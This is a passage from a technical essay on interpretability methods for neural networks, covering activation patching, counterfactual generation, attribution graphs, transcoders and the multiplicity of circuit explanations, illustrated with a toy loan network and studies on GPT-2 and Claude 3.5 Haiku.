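- Intervention: does replacing those activations change how often the model refuses? If so, they affect refusal under the conditions tested, but other mechanisms may also do so, and a new way of tricking the model might bypass them.
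- Counterfactual: given one harmful request that the model did answer, which change to the activations would have made it refuse?

They say counterfactual claims "remain largely unverifiable without controlled supervision". In a pilot study of 186 claims from 50 papers, they found that about half could be read as claiming more than the evidence supported.

Joshi and colleagues base their main argument on the question of whether a model that completes "The Eiffel Tower is in" with "Paris" would have written "Rome" if its layer 5 activations had come from a prompt about the Colosseum. In Pearl's method, one infers the hidden factors behind the actual outcome, makes the change, and then works out the new outcome with those factors held fixed. They say that activation patching performs only the second step, because it lacks a structural causal model, a set of equations that determines every variable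 from its causes.

This argument is convincing in medicine, where nobody can rerun a patient's illness, but it is much weaker for a neural network that always gives the same output for the same input. Such a network has no hidden factors to infer once we know the input and the weights, and its own operations are the structural equations. Mueller and colleagues similarly describe a model's computation graph as, by definition, the full causal graph from its inputs to its output probabilities. One can answer the question about layer 5 by running the network on the Eiffel Tower prompt, overwriting the layer and reading the output. The result applies to that individual run, and anyone with the weights can check it.

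However, the change must be fully specified, which means stating which activations change, what their new values are, and whether later components recompute or stay as they were. Joshi and colleagues make a similar point, that counterfactuals require specifying what to hold fixed. They also ask, as an open question, when patching and counterfactual reasoning coincide in transformers. If the network is deterministic and the change is fully specified, the two coincide exactly.

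Their refusal question is harder because it does not specify a change. Rerunning the model can verify any proposed answer, but there may be many correct ones. For example, overwriting all the activations in a late layer with values from a request that the model refused would probably make it refuse, but would explain very little.

### Does an edit change the concept it names?

Most people would rather ask about concepts than activations. For example, they might ask whether a model would still have refused a request if it had not thought the request was dangerous. To answer, a researcher can remove a feature labelled "danger" and rerun the model, but this shows only the effect of removing that feature, not whether the label is right.

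Joshi and colleagues discuss this problem for steering, in which researchers add a direction to a model's activations to make it, for example, more likely to refuse. The change in behaviour shows that the direction can control refusal, but the same direction may also affect politeness or caution, and other directions may control refusal equally well. They want evidence that the direction works on other kinds of prompt, leaves unrelated behaviour alone and combines with other interventions as expected. The loan network has the same ambiguity, because describing the patch to h1 as "raising income to 5" would be wrong even though the patched run was correct.

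The effect of one patch may also change when something else changes. Suppose an output is a + b + 5ab, and both a and b are 0 in the original run. Setting either one alone to 1 gives an output of 1, so someone who added the two effects would expect 2 from patching both, but the actual output is 7.

In *What Can Activation Patching Actually Establish?*, Kadu, Kalyanasundaram and Krishnan (2026) calculated how much single patches can miss when each component responds linearly to earlier ones. If the output is a cubic polynomial in two activations, it has ten coefficients, but single patches provide only seven independent constraints on them. For five activations, they provide 16 constraints on 56 coefficients. Patching several components together can supply the missing constraints.

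Kadu and colleagues also tested the assumption in GPT-2 small's circuit for the Mary and John task. They measured the effect of an attention head that helps write the name to the output, then changed an earlier head that influences it and measured the effect again. In the median run, the effect changed by 2.62% of its typical size, and a repeat on 24 new prompts also found small changes. They treat the result as exploratory, but it suggests that this effect is stable enough to reuse.

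### Using the same random draws

A chatbot usually chooses each token at random, according to the probabilities the model computes, so a change in its text after an edit may be due to chance. Comparing many texts from each version shows the average effect of the edit. To find out what one particular text would have been, a researcher needs to use the same random draws in both runs.

Ravfogel, Svete and colleagues (2024), in *Gumbel Counterfactual Generation From Language Models*, do this with a mathematical result known as the Gumbel-max trick. For each possible token w, the computer draws a random number u(w) from a bell-like but lopsided distribution, called the Gumbel distribution, and adds it to the token's logit. It then picks the token with the highest total:

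next token = the w with the largest logit(w) + u(w)

This method selects each token with exactly the probability that the model assigns to it. Fixing the random numbers also fixes the text, so a researcher can edit the model and generate the text again with the same numbers.

For example, suppose a model gives token A a probability of 0.6 and token B a probability of 0.4, so A's logit is 0.41 higher. If the random numbers are 0.3 for A and 0.5 for B, A still wins by 0.21. If an edit raises A's probability to 0.7, A wins by more. If it instead lowers that probability to 0.5, the logits are equal and B wins by 0.2. With the same random numbers, the choice can switch from A to B only if the edit makes B more likely relative to A. *Evaluation of Large Language Models via Coupled Token Generation* (2025) calls this property counterfactual stability.

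Other ways of sampling can give a different counterfactual even when the probabilities are the same. Suppose tokens A, B and C have probabilities of 0.4, 0.3 and 0.3, and the computer lays these probabilities end to end on a line from 0 to 1 and picks a random point. A point at 0.6 falls in B's section. Now suppose an edit changes the probabilities to 0.1, 0.45 and 0.45. The same point falls in C's section, although B and C are still equally likely. Under the Gumbel method, the token would still be B.

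The probabilities alone therefore do not determine what a particular text would have been. This is the strongest reason for Joshi and colleagues' doubts about verification, but the operator can solve the problem by recording how the computer sampled the text and which random numbers it used. Anyone with that record can replay the run with an edit. *Gumbel Machine* (2026) describes a system that records the random numbers behind a piece of simulated student writing, then reuses them with a prompt that asks for work deserving a different mark.

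If nobody recorded the random numbers, Ravfogel and colleagues can draw a set that would have produced the observed text. At each position, they draw a total (logit plus random number) for the token that appeared, draw lower totals for all the other tokens, and subtract the logits to get the random numbers. Many sets of random numbers are consistent with the same text, so the method gives a range of possible counterfactuals. It also assumes that the text came from Gumbel sampling. The researchers justify this assumption by its simplicity and its long use in research on how people make choices, but neither reason shows how a computer sampled a given text.

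They used the method to test whether common edits change only what researchers intend. One edit altered the weights of GPT2-XL so that the model would place the Louvre in Rome instead of Paris. The edited model's text differed from the original by about 10–15% on 500 sentences that began with the first words of random Wikipedia sentences and had little to do with the Louvre. This edit was among the most precise they tested. Some of the difference arises because one changed word can alter everything after it.

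They then took 75 sentences in which the original model had placed the Louvre in Paris. With the edit, 54.6% of the new versions placed it in Rome, and the rest still placed it in Paris. Other details also changed. In one sentence, Bernard le Gendre established the Louvre in Paris in 1308, but in the new version Pope Hadrian established it in Rome in 1108. The pope may be a side effect of the edit, or the model may associate Rome with popes. Using the same random draws rules out chance as the cause, but it does not show which of these explanations is right.

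## What the trace of one input settles about other inputs

Suppose the refused applicant, who has an income of 3 and a debt of 2, asks what the loan network would have decided with an income of 5. Someone who has only the trace of the refusal cannot answer. To prove this, consider a twin network with the same hidden units and the same threshold, but with a weight of 0 on the second unit instead of −3:

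loan network: s = h1 − 3·h2

twin: s = h1 + 0·h2

| Quantity | Loan network at (3, 2) | Twin at (3, 2) | Loan network at (5, 2) | Twin at (5, 2) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| h1 | 1 | 1 | 3 | 3 |
| h2 | 0 | 0 | 1 | 1 |
| Score s | 1 | 1 | 0 | 3 |
| Output | refusal | refusal | refusal | approval |

At (3, 2) the second unit outputs 0, so its weight has no effect. The two traces match in all eight entries, including the sums of 1 and −1 that enter the hidden units. This trace is therefore compatible with either a refusal or an approval at (5, 2), and no analysis of it could show which is right.

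Any other weight on the second unit would leave the trace unchanged too. A trace of the run at (5, 2) would determine that weight, because 3 + w·1 equals the recorded score of 0 only if w is −3. But if the network had a third unit that switched on at an income of 10, it would be 0 in both traces, and its weight would remain unknown.

Someone who also has the weights can rerun the network with an income of 5 without using the original trace. An internal counterfactual may hold some activations at their original values, but the weights also make it possible to recover those values by rerunning the network on the original application.

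The proof also applies to attribution graphs, even though their connections depend on the weights. The second unit contributes 0 × −3 = 0 to the score in the loan network and 0 × 0 = 0 in the twin, so the graphs for (3, 2) are identical.

### How far the local formula reaches

The earlier rule that the applicant's score equals income minus 2 is a case of a local formula, s = i − d. This formula is exact as long as income is at least as large as debt and no larger than 4. Elsewhere, a different set of hidden units is active and the score follows a different formula:

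| Income and debt | Active units | Score |
|---|---|---|
| i between d and 4 | h1 | i − d |
| i above 4 and above d | h1 and h2 | 12 − 2i − d |
| i below d and below 4 | neither | 0 |
| i above 4 but below d | h2 | 12 − 3i |

With debt at 2, the local formula correctly predicts approval at incomes from 3.5 to 4. At 4.25 it gives a score of 2.25 instead of the actual 1.5, but it still predicts the right decision because 1.5 is just enough for approval. Above 4.25 the network refuses every application, while the formula still predicts approval.

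A graph for (3, 2) shows contributions of 3 from income and −2 from debt. Dividing these by the input values gives the weights of the local formula, 1 and −1. The loan network and its twin both follow this formula up to an income of 4, so the graph gives the right answer for either network as long as the same units stay active. The graph does not show where the formula stops working. Finding that point requires the sum entering the inactive second unit, −1, which is in the trace, and that unit's weight on income, 1. With these values, income can rise by 1 before the unit switches on.

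Every network built from ReLU units divides its inputs into regions and applies one linear formula in each. A language model has a vast number of units, and its attention layers add steps that no linear formula matches exactly. Changing one word of a prompt also changes the input abruptly, so it may switch many units on or off at once.

### How circuit tracing builds a stand-in for one prompt

Anyone with a language model's weights can rerun it on a new prompt, but this gives only the new output. Researchers want a description of the computation that is simple enough to understand and still accurate when something changes. The attribution graphs of Ameisen and colleagues at the AI company Anthropic are a prominent attempt to provide one.

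Between its layers of attention heads, a transformer has multilayer perceptrons (MLPs), which process the information at each position in the text using neurons much like the loan network's hidden units. Single neurons often respond to several unrelated concepts. Ameisen and colleagues therefore trained a second network, called a cross-layer transcoder, to do the MLPs' work with features that are easier to interpret. It works as follows:

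1. At each layer, the transcoder reads the model's internal state x and computes its features' activations, a = JumpReLU(W_enc · x). JumpReLU keeps any number above a threshold and replaces the rest with zero.
2. It predicts the output of each MLP by adding up the contributions of the active features at that layer and all earlier ones.
3. Training reduces the difference between predicted and actual outputs, with a penalty for having many features active at once.

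The largest transcoder for an 18-layer research model had 10 million features, with an average of 88 active at each token. The largest for Claude 3.5 Haiku, a commercial model, had 30 million, with an average of 235 active at each token.

Substituting the transcoder for the MLPs produces a replacement model, which makes mistakes. To correct it for a particular prompt, Ameisen and colleagues add an error term to each predicted MLP output, equal to the transcoder's error on that prompt. They also freeze the attention patterns (how much each position draws on every other) and the divisors that rescale the model's internal state at their values from the original run. The result, a local replacement model, gives exactly the same output as the original model on that prompt. *Latent Planning Emerges with Scale* adds that the two models behave identically only on that prompt, because the error terms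 are specific to it.

The loan network shows why the exact match is weak evidence. Suppose a stand-in predicts the score as 0.9 × (i − d). At (3, 2) it gives 0.9, so an error term of 0.1 brings the total to exactly 1, the true score. If the error term stays at 0.1, the total is 1.9 at (3, 1), close to the true score of 2. At (5, 2) the total is 2.8, an approval, although the true score is 0. Even a stand-in that always predicted 0 would match exactly at (3, 2), with an error term of 1. Ameisen and colleagues acknowledge that the match does not guarantee that the two models use the same mechanisms. They compare the local model to a Taylor approximation, which agrees with a curve at one point and diverges from it further away.

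### From the stand-in to a readable graph

The graph has nodes for the tokens of the prompt, the active features, the error terms and the possible next tokens. As in the loan network, the strength of the edge from a source s to a target t is the source's activation times a weight:

A(s→t) = a(s) · w(s→t)

The weight w(s→t) adds up every direct route from the source to the target, including routes through attention heads with their patterns frozen. Freezing the patterns makes these routes linear, so the total input to each feature is the sum of its incoming edges. Hanna, Piotrowski and colleagues explain in *circuit-tracer* (2025) that this lets researchers calculate each direct effect exactly, whereas earlier gradient methods only estimated it. Their open-source software does this for models with up to 14 billion parameters.

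Ameisen and colleagues then prune the graph. They ignore the signs of the edges and rescale them so that the inputs to each node add up to 1. If one feature supplies 0.5 of a second feature's input, and the second supplies 0.4 of the output's, the route through both has a strength of 0.2. With the rescaled edges in a matrix N, the total over routes of every length is

B = N + N² + N³ + ... = (I − N)⁻¹ − I

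Pruning the traced graph keeps the nodes that account for about 80% of the influence on the output, then the edges that account for about 98% of the remaining influence. This typically leaves a tenth of the nodes and one edge in 500. It removes connections that are negligible on the traced prompt but might be large on another.

In one example, the 18-layer model completes "Fact: Michael Jordan plays the sport of" with "basketball", which it gives a 65% probability. The graph has two main paths. One runs from "plays" and "sport" to features that promote the names of sports in general. The other runs from Jordan's name to features for basketball, which raise the score of "basketball" and lower that of "football". When the researchers suppressed the features at the start of either path, the output changed a lot but the other path changed much less. The graph therefore suggests that a different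 athlete's name would alter the second path and leave the first mostly intact.

### How well the stand-in responds to changes

In one of three broader tests, Ameisen and colleagues ran the replacement model without error terms or freezing and compared its most likely next token with the original model's. A single error anywhere can spoil the output in this test. The two models agreed 50% of the time for the largest transcoder of the 18-layer model. The researchers left out easy cases by keeping only tokens that the original predicted correctly with less than 80% confidence, so agreement on ordinary text might be higher.

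In another test, on 20 prompts, the researchers removed each feature in turn from the original model, measured how much later features changed, and compared these changes with the influence the graph assigned to each pair of features. The rank correlation was 0.72, where 1 would mean identical rankings. This is good evidence that the graphs identify which features influence which others, but the test was lenient. It compared the sizes of effects, not their direction. The researchers also held attention patterns fixed during the removals, so direct effects were almost certain to agree with the graph and only indirect effects really tested it.

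In the hardest test, Ameisen and colleagues applied the same disturbance to the local replacement model and the original, then compared the resulting changes in their internal states. They used cosine similarity, which is 1 when two changes point in the same direction and 0 when they are unrelated. One layer after the disturbance, it was about 0.8. The discrepancies grew over later layers, and the predicted size of the change could become badly wrong. The researchers suspect these errors come from freezing the divisors, which adjust to the size of the internal state in the original model.

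They call this match between the two models' responses mechanistic faithfulness. It matters more for counterfactual questions than the match on the original prompt, because every such question involves a change. Changing a word in the prompt alters the computation from the first layer on, so errors can build up through all the layers. None of the three tests checked whether a graph made from one prompt predicts the model's answer to another.

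*Natural Language Autoencoders Identify Without Explaining* (2026) presses the philosophical objection that an attribution graph explains the stand-in model, and explains the original model only if the stand-in is faithful to it. The stand-in is like a laboratory organism that a biologist studies to understand another species. But the paper also accepts that experiments on features provide a partly independent check, because researchers change a feature and measure the effect in the original model. A bad stand-in would tend to predict effects that don't appear there.

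The error terms are a separate limit because nobody can interpret them. Ameisen and colleagues tested Claude 3.5 Haiku on a request for password-stealing code, disguised with misspellings and odd capital letters. The model refused, but nearly all the nodes on the disguised words were error terms, so the researchers could not trace where the refusal came from. Their replacement score measures the share of influence from prompt to output that passes only through features, and it was 0.61 in one representative graph. Later designs have raised the score only a little. *Cross-Layer TopK* (2026) describes a transcoder that sets one total number of active features for all layers instead of a fixed number for each layer. This change improved the score by 0.04 on 100 prompts.

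### Correct outputs from the wrong steps

Even a transcoder with no error at all can work differently from the model it imitates. Olah (2025), in *A Toy Model of Mechanistic (Un)Faithfulness*, demonstrated this with a network that takes a list of numbers and returns the absolute value of each, using two units per number:

|x| = ReLU(x) + ReLU(−x)

A transcoder trained on varied lists learned these same units. Olah then made one list, with 1 in the first three places and 0 everywhere else, appear repeatedly in the training data. When this list made up 5% of the data, the transcoder learned an extra feature, absent from the network itself, that detected the whole list and produced the whole answer.

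For the repeated list, the transcoder's output is correct, but the transcoder misrepresents which numbers it depends on. The network's second output depends only on the second number, while the transcoder's also depends on the first and third, because all three help activate the extra feature. Olah proposes training the transcoder to match both the network's outputs and how they respond to small changes in its inputs. For the toy network, this removed the extra feature. Olah presents the work as preliminary and doubts that a perfect match would be desirable in a real model, where single neurons help represent several features.

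A related problem affects cross-layer transcoders in particular. *Cross-Layer Transcoders are incentivized to learn Unfaithful Circuits*, a 2026 conference paper, uses a network that takes four yes-or-no inputs and outputs yes if exactly one of the first two and exactly one of the last two are yes. The researchers' post on LessWrong, an online forum, gives the details. They set the weights by hand so that the first layer checks each pair and the second layer combines the results. A cross-layer transcoder learned to reproduce the network's output on all 16 possible inputs without using any second-layer features. It had memorised the four combinations that lead to yes and wrote the final answer directly from the first layer.

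This transcoder is right on all 16 inputs, so it answers every input counterfactual correctly, but it gets an internal counterfactual wrong. Cutting the connection between the two layers destroys the original network's answer. The transcoder's answer does not pass through that connection, so we would expect the cut to have no effect on it.

The researchers attribute this shortcut to the penalty on active features. Once a feature is active, letting it write to later layers adds little to the penalty, whereas activating another feature in a later layer adds much more. Transcoders trained separately for each layer cannot take the shortcut. For real language models the evidence is indirect, because nobody knows the true circuits. In Gemma 2 2B, a small Google model, graphs from a cross-layer transcoder showed nearly all of the contribution to the output coming from the first two layers, while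 graphs from separate transcoders showed it spread fairly evenly over all the layers.

### Features that stayed inactive

Attribution graphs normally show only active features, so the graph for the refused applicant would leave out the loan network's second unit, even though that unit is why an income of 5 would not help.

Claude 3.5 Haiku answers "Basketball" when asked which sport Michael Jordan plays. When asked the same about Michael Batkin, an invented person, it apologises and says it can find no record of him. Ameisen and colleagues describe a circuit that explains the difference. A group of "can't answer" features is active by default when a user asks a question, and features for familiar people and known answers suppress it. Batkin's name does not activate the suppressing features, so the model declines.

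The "can't answer" features are mostly missing from the graph for the Jordan question because Jordan's name suppressed them. The graph explains why the model answered basketball rather than football, but not why it answered instead of declining. Someone who wants to know when the model will make up an answer needs to know why it doesn't decline.

Anthropic researchers found the missing features by comparing the two prompts and looking for features active on at least one. They then tested the circuit by intervening on it. When they activated the "known answer" features on the Batkin question, the model named a seemingly random sport. When they suppressed those features on the Jordan question, its reply sometimes suggested uncertainty. But activating the features for unfamiliar names on the Jordan question was not enough to make the model decline, so the account is incomplete.

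Comparing pairs of prompts also works in the loan network, where comparing the runs at (3, 2) and (5, 2) reveals the second unit. But someone has to choose the second prompt, and a poor choice will miss the feature that matters. Tens of millions of features are inactive on any prompt. Ameisen and colleagues suggest searching only those that become active when a single active feature is removed, but had not tried this.

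### Weights that apply to every prompt

Another way to find inactive features is to look directly at the weights between features. The weight of −3 distinguishes the loan network from its twin whether or not the second unit is active. *Transcoders Find Interpretable LLM Feature Circuits* (2024) showed how to separate a circuit into terms that depend on the input and terms that do not. In Ameisen and colleagues' graphs, the part of an edge that does not depend on the input comes from paths that bypass attention.

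These fixed weights are hard to read because they connect millions of features, and many of the connected pairs are never active together on real text. A large weight between such a pair can have no effect. The researchers had more success with a narrow task, adding two numbers from 0 to 99. They gave Claude 3.5 Haiku all 10,000 of these sums and kept only the features active on at least ten of them. Most of the remaining connections made sense. For example, a feature for adding a number ending in 6 to one ending in 9 promoted features for sums ending in 5.

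The resulting account applies to many sums and partly predicts the effects of interventions. For 36 + 59, suppressing the features for the final 6 changed the answer from 95 to 98, as if the model had added 9 and 9 in the ones place. By the same logic, suppressing the features for the final 9 should have given an answer ending in 2, since 6 + 6 = 12, but the model answered 91.

To find connections that hold across text in general, Ameisen and colleagues gave more weight to those between features that are often active together. This brought out more interpretable connections, but it hides those in which one feature always keeps another inactive, as when a familiar name suppresses "can't answer" features.

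### What frozen attention hides

The most serious gap in the original method is that it doesn't explain attention patterns. At each position, an attention head calculates a score for every position it could draw on, turns the scores into weights that add up to 1, and passes on a weighted mixture of the information at those positions. The method freezes these weights, called the attention pattern, at their original values, so the graph shows what information moved but not why the head gave each position the weight it did. *Feature Superposition in Neural Networks* (2026), a survey, also treats attention routing as something such a graph doesn't explain.

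Ameisen and colleagues illustrate the problem with a multiple-choice question about the year the Second World War ended, with the options (A) 1776, (B) 1945 and (C) 1865. Claude 3.5 Haiku answers B. The attribution graph correctly traces this answer to a feature that marks the text after the letter B, but it doesn't show how the model picked that option.

Suppose the question had listed 1865 as option B and 1945 as option C. A model that knows the date should then answer C. But a local replacement model with the original attention pattern would still draw on the position of option B and probably still answer B. The graph fails on this counterfactual because the change works mainly through attention. Ameisen and colleagues found that this limit made their graphs "essentially useless" in many cases.

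A few months later, Kamath, Ameisen and colleagues (2025), in *Tracing Attention Computation Through Feature Interactions*, filled in much of the gap. An attention score is the product of a query, computed at the position doing the looking, and a key, computed at the position it looks at. If the query is a sum of two features, q1 + q2, and the key is k1 + k2, the score is

q1·k1 + q1·k2 + q2·k1 + q2·k2

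Each term shows how much one pair of features increases or decreases the head's attention. The method also measures how much each head contributes to each edge of the graph, so researchers know which heads to examine.

For the multiple-choice question, the important heads responded to "correct answer" features on the text of option B. They attended to such features somewhat in any context, and more strongly when the prompt called for a multiple-choice answer. Weakening these features on option B and adding them to option A or C shifted the model's answer. Answering the question about reordered options requires this kind of information.

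Kamath and colleagues also found an unexpected mechanism in Claude 3.5 Haiku. When the model is asked whether a banana is yellow, some attention heads attend to "banana" if the stated colour fits, and others do so if it does not. The model does not seem to work out the banana's colour first and then compare it with yellow. Replacing a "yellow" feature with a "red" one in the queries of these heads changed the answer from yes to no. The same heads appeared to help check sums such as 18 + 5 = 23, so a finding from one prompt carried over to a very different one.

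The new method still has error terms that hide how the "correct answer" features arise. Positions compete for a head's attention, and the method doesn't automatically identify why the head attended less to the others. To make the heads' contributions tractable, Kamath and colleagues replaced the transcoders with sparse autoencoders, which lose the linear connections through the MLPs. They warn that the resulting graphs may be more specific to the prompt.

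*Intrinsically Interpretable Attention via Sparse Post-Training* (2025) describes extra training that makes GPT-2's heads attend to fewer positions. In ten pruned graphs, explaining 90% of the attribution took 16.1 times fewer pairs of positions and 3.4 times fewer heads than in the ordinary model. But the simpler graphs describe the retrained model, so they do not establish what the ordinary GPT-2 would do.

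### Circuits made of neurons

Researchers can avoid error terms by building graphs from the model's own neurons. Ameisen and colleagues had found neurons much worse than transcoder features, but later work has had better results with them. Arora, Wu and colleagues (2026), in *Language Model Circuits Are Sparse in the Neuron Basis*, studied how Llama 3.1 8B makes a verb agree with its subject, as in "the parents are". With a better estimate of each neuron's importance, they needed only about 200 neurons. Setting all the others to their average values left the model's preference for the correct verb form almost unchanged, and setting the 200 to their averages almost eliminated it.

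The method still holds attention fixed when it estimates importance, so it has the same limit. But Arora and colleagues ran these checks on the original model rather than on a substitute for it.

Shabalin and Piotrowski (2026), in *Comparing Sparsified MLPs and Transcoders*, compared neurons and transcoders more directly. They kept only the most active neurons in each MLP and trained a small correction to the output. The resulting model predicted the original's next-token probabilities better than a transcoder did, though it reproduced the MLPs' outputs less accurately. In the later layers, over half of the transcoders' feature activity came from features that nearly copied a single neuron. These features matched how the MLP responds to small changes in its input. The remaining features matched those responses less well, which is the discrepancy Olah had warned about.

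Transcoders kept an advantage over neurons for narrow concepts. Shabalin and Piotrowski looked for the transcoder feature and the neuron that best detected each of 1,500 two-word phrases. The feature responded most strongly to the phrase itself in 75.6% of cases, while the neuron almost never did.

Arora and colleagues tested whether a neuron found on one prompt has the same role on others. They used 50 questions like "What is the capital of the state containing Dallas?", to which the answer is Austin. For the Dallas question, they picked out 23 neurons in six groups, including one for Texas and one for naming a capital. Suppressing the Texas group made the model name the capitals of other states. They then varied the activation of the most influential neuron in the capital-naming group on all 50 questions. For most questions, this alone changed the model's top answer from the capital to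 the state.

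## Why different analyses of one model can give different answers

Suppose two analysts study the loan network using only applicants with incomes up to £40,000. One includes both hidden units in the circuit. The other leaves out the second unit because it is 0 for all these applicants. Both circuits reproduce every decision in the data, but the smaller one behaves like the twin network in the previous section. If the refused applicant had an income of £50,000, the smaller circuit would approve the loan and the full circuit would refuse it.

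Rerunning the network shows which analyst is right. But people cannot try every change to a large model, which is partly why they rely on circuits, so the answer they get may depend on which circuit they have.

Statisticians call a model identifiable if data can determine a single value for each of its parameters. *Everything, Everywhere, All at Once* (Méloux, Portet and colleagues, 2025) applies the term to an explanation that is the only one to meet a given set of standards. Two explanations of the same behaviour are incompatible if they describe different algorithms or place the same algorithm in different parts of the network.

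### Counting the explanations of a small network

Méloux and colleagues trained a network with two hidden layers of three neurons to compute XOR, which is 1 when exactly one of two inputs is 1. The network was small enough for them to check every possible circuit.

Some researchers look for a circuit first and then interpret it. To test this approach, Méloux and colleagues ran each part of the network by itself and found 85 circuits that made no mistakes. They then tried to interpret each circuit's neurons as logic gates, such as AND and OR, and found 45,543 interpretations that fitted the neurons' activations, an average of about 536 per circuit.

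Other researchers start with an algorithm and look for neurons that implement it, using the swap test from causal abstraction. Méloux and colleagues tried two algorithms for XOR. Both got perfect scores, with a total of 159 different ways to map them onto the network.

Larger networks had more explanations. As the hidden layers widened from two neurons to five, the median number of explanations rose from 38 to 910,000 for the circuit-first approach and from 8 to 3,700 for the algorithm-first approach. No network had exactly one circuit interpretation. Training a network on several logic gates at once reduced the number of explanations, but going beyond four gates did not reduce it further. In a larger network that distinguished handwritten zeros from ones, the last few layers alone contained 3,209 valid circuits.

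Circuits that differ by a single connection are counted separately in these totals, so the totals overstate the number of substantially different accounts. But the problem goes beyond small variations, as the two XOR algorithms show. Méloux and colleagues doubt that choosing the simplest explanation would solve it, since one extra neuron is a poor reason to reject an entirely different account. They suggest either accepting several explanations if they are useful, or adopting stricter standards, such as requiring a causal justification for leaving a component out. They acknowledge that language models may differ from their toy networks, but say that anyone who expects the problem to disappear in larger models needs to show why.

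### Breaking ties between circuits

Interventions can rule out some explanations that ordinary inputs can't. *The Dead Salmons of AI Interpretability* (2025) gives a very simple example. Two units, A and B, each copy an input X that is 0 or 1, and the output is 1 if either unit is 1. A circuit with only A gives the right output for both inputs, and so does a circuit with only B. They are the same size, so preferring the smaller circuit doesn't help. Setting one unit at a time does:

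| Intervention | Whole network | A only | B only |
|---|---|---|---|
| X = 1, A set to 0 | 1 | 0 | 1 |
| X = 0, A set to 1 | 1 | 1 | 0 |
| X = 1, B set to 0 | 1 | 1 | 0 |
| X = 0, B set to 1 | 1 | 0 | 1 |

Each of the small circuits is wrong twice. Only a circuit that includes both units is right every time.

An online series called "Which Circuit Is It?" tried to break ties in a trained XOR network with two hidden layers of two neurons. Several circuits gave the right answer on all four inputs, and trying noisy or extreme inputs did not settle which was best. The fourth post, *Comparing Across Possible Worlds*, describes four patching tests, which combine a "clean" run with a "corrupted" run on a different input. Two are the usual tests of sufficiency and necessity, applied to a whole circuit. The other two patch everything outside the circuit instead:

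- Completeness: if everything outside the circuit takes its clean activations in the corrupted run, does the clean answer still fail to return?
- Independence: if everything outside the circuit takes its corrupted activations in the clean run, does the clean answer survive?

Several circuits had perfect scores for sufficiency and necessity, but only circuit 34 had the highest scores for both completeness and independence. The effect of the rest of the network therefore separated the candidates, and an analyst who tests only the circuit would miss it. However, the scores could not distinguish versions of circuit 34 that had the same neurons but different connections.

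### How circuits vary with the data and the method

Nobody can list every circuit in a language model, so researchers use methods that rank connections, like those in the MIB benchmark. In *Mechanistic Interpretability as Statistical Estimation*, Méloux, Portet and Peyrard (2026) measured how much the results vary. They first computed the exact effect of patching each connection in GPT-2 small on the sentences about Mary and John. The standard deviation of a connection's effect across prompts was often about half its average. With a popular fast approximation, the standard deviation was often larger than the average.

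They then changed the prompts and searched for circuits again in GPT-2 small and two Llama models. The table shows the average overlap between pairs of circuits, which is the number of connections in both divided by the number in at least one. It also shows how often a circuit's answer differed from the full model's.

| Change to the prompts | Average overlap | Answers that differed from the model's |
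|---|---|---|
| Resampling the original set, with repeats | 0.56 | 44% |
| Generating a new set | 0.79 | 30% |
| Paraphrasing | 0.80 | 15% |

The paraphrasing results leave out a grammar task that the other two include, so the rows are not fully comparable. The high error rates also mean that many of these circuits were poor explanations, and poor explanations can differ from one another more than good ones can.

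Circuits that match the model equally well can be very different. In one task, a Llama model had to name a later year than the one in the prompt. Two versions of the circuit-finding method, which differed in how they combined scores across prompts and which replacement activations they used, produced circuits with an overlap of only 0.086. The circuits' answers differed from the model's on 19% and 20% of prompts.

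The choice of contrast input also affects which circuit is found. When Méloux and colleagues created contrasts in their variance study by adding random noise to the prompt's internal representation, the circuits changed with the amount of noise. In GPT-2 small, the overlap between circuits varied most at a noise level of about 0.2. Some of this variation is legitimate, because changing the contrast changes the question being studied. *Induction Meets Biology* (2026) compared four kinds of contrast input in models that process protein sequences. The resulting circuits differed in size, but all of them included the same core mechanism for detecting repeated segments.

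Méloux and colleagues recommend that researchers test several settings and contrasts, and report how much a circuit changes when they resample the data. They note that their overlap measure treats every connection as equally important, so it could miss a stable core of connections when the others vary.

In *Explanation Multiplicity*, Mahale (2026) asked whether such differences would matter to a regulator. The EU's AI Act requires providers to document the general logic of high-risk systems. Mahale ran 15,840 combinations of published settings on GPT-2 small for the Mary and John task, and translated each resulting circuit into a standard statement about where in the model the behaviour arises and how many components it involves. Just under half of the combinations produced a usable circuit. Half of all pairs of circuits overlapped by 4% or less, and 73% of pairs led to different statements.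 The most common statement attributed the behaviour mainly to early layers, and the second most common attributed it to late layers.

Part of the disagreement arose because the circuits ranged from 10 to 10,000 connections. When Mahale compared only circuits of the same size, and only what they implied about location, 27% of pairs still disagreed. The study covers one model and one task, but it shows that two competent analysts could write contradictory reports about the same system.

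### States that no input produces

Patching the loan network can produce a result that no applicant could get. An applicant with an income of 10 and no debt has an h1 of 10 and an h2 of 6. Copying that h1 into the refused applicant's run gives an h1 of 10, an h2 of 0 and a score of 10, which is an approval. But a surplus of 10 requires an income of at least 10, which makes h2 at least 6, and no application can score above 4. The patched run correctly shows the effect of setting h1 to 10, but it isn't evidence about how the network handles applications.

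Grant, Han and colleagues (2025), in *Addressing Divergent Representations from Causal Interventions on Neural Networks*, show that interventions often can't easily avoid creating states outside a model's natural range. Suppose the natural values of two activations fill a circle of radius r. Combining the horizontal value from the circle's rightmost point with the vertical value from its top point gives a state √2·r from the centre, which is outside the circle. Patching individual activations is guaranteed to stay within the natural range only if that range is a rectangular box with sides parallel to the activation axes. Grant and colleagues also tested three common methods on real models, including sparse autoencoders and a form of distributed alignment search, and all three produced states that differed noticeably from natural ones.

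They consider the difference harmless if it doesn't affect the computation the researcher is making a claim about. For example, if a unit doesn't affect the score, setting it to 100 would be unnatural but wouldn't change any decision. Similarly, if later layers depend only on whether a number is positive or negative, an unusually large positive number has the same effect as an ordinary one. But whether a change is harmless depends on the claim, because a change that doesn't alter the final output could still mislead someone about the steps in between.

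Grant and colleagues give a small example of a harmful case. A network assigns class A when the sum of three ReLU units is above 0, and class B otherwise. There are two natural states for each class. To turn B into A, a researcher adds the average difference between the classes to each B state:

| State | Unit 1 | Unit 2 | Unit 3 | Sum |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| A, first state | 0.25 | 0 | 0 | 0.25 |
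| A, second state | 0 | 0.5 | 0 | 0.5 |
| B, either state | 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| B, first state, with difference added | 0 | 0 | 0.5 | 0.5 |
| B, second state, with difference added | 0.25 | 0 | 0 | 0.25 |

The intervention changes the output from B to A for both B states. But for the first B state, this result depends entirely on the third unit, which is never active in a natural run. Someone who looked only at the output would wrongly conclude that they had found what makes the network output A. In an extended version of the network, the same intervention produces class A in some contexts and an unexpected third class in others, so testing only one context could miss the problem.

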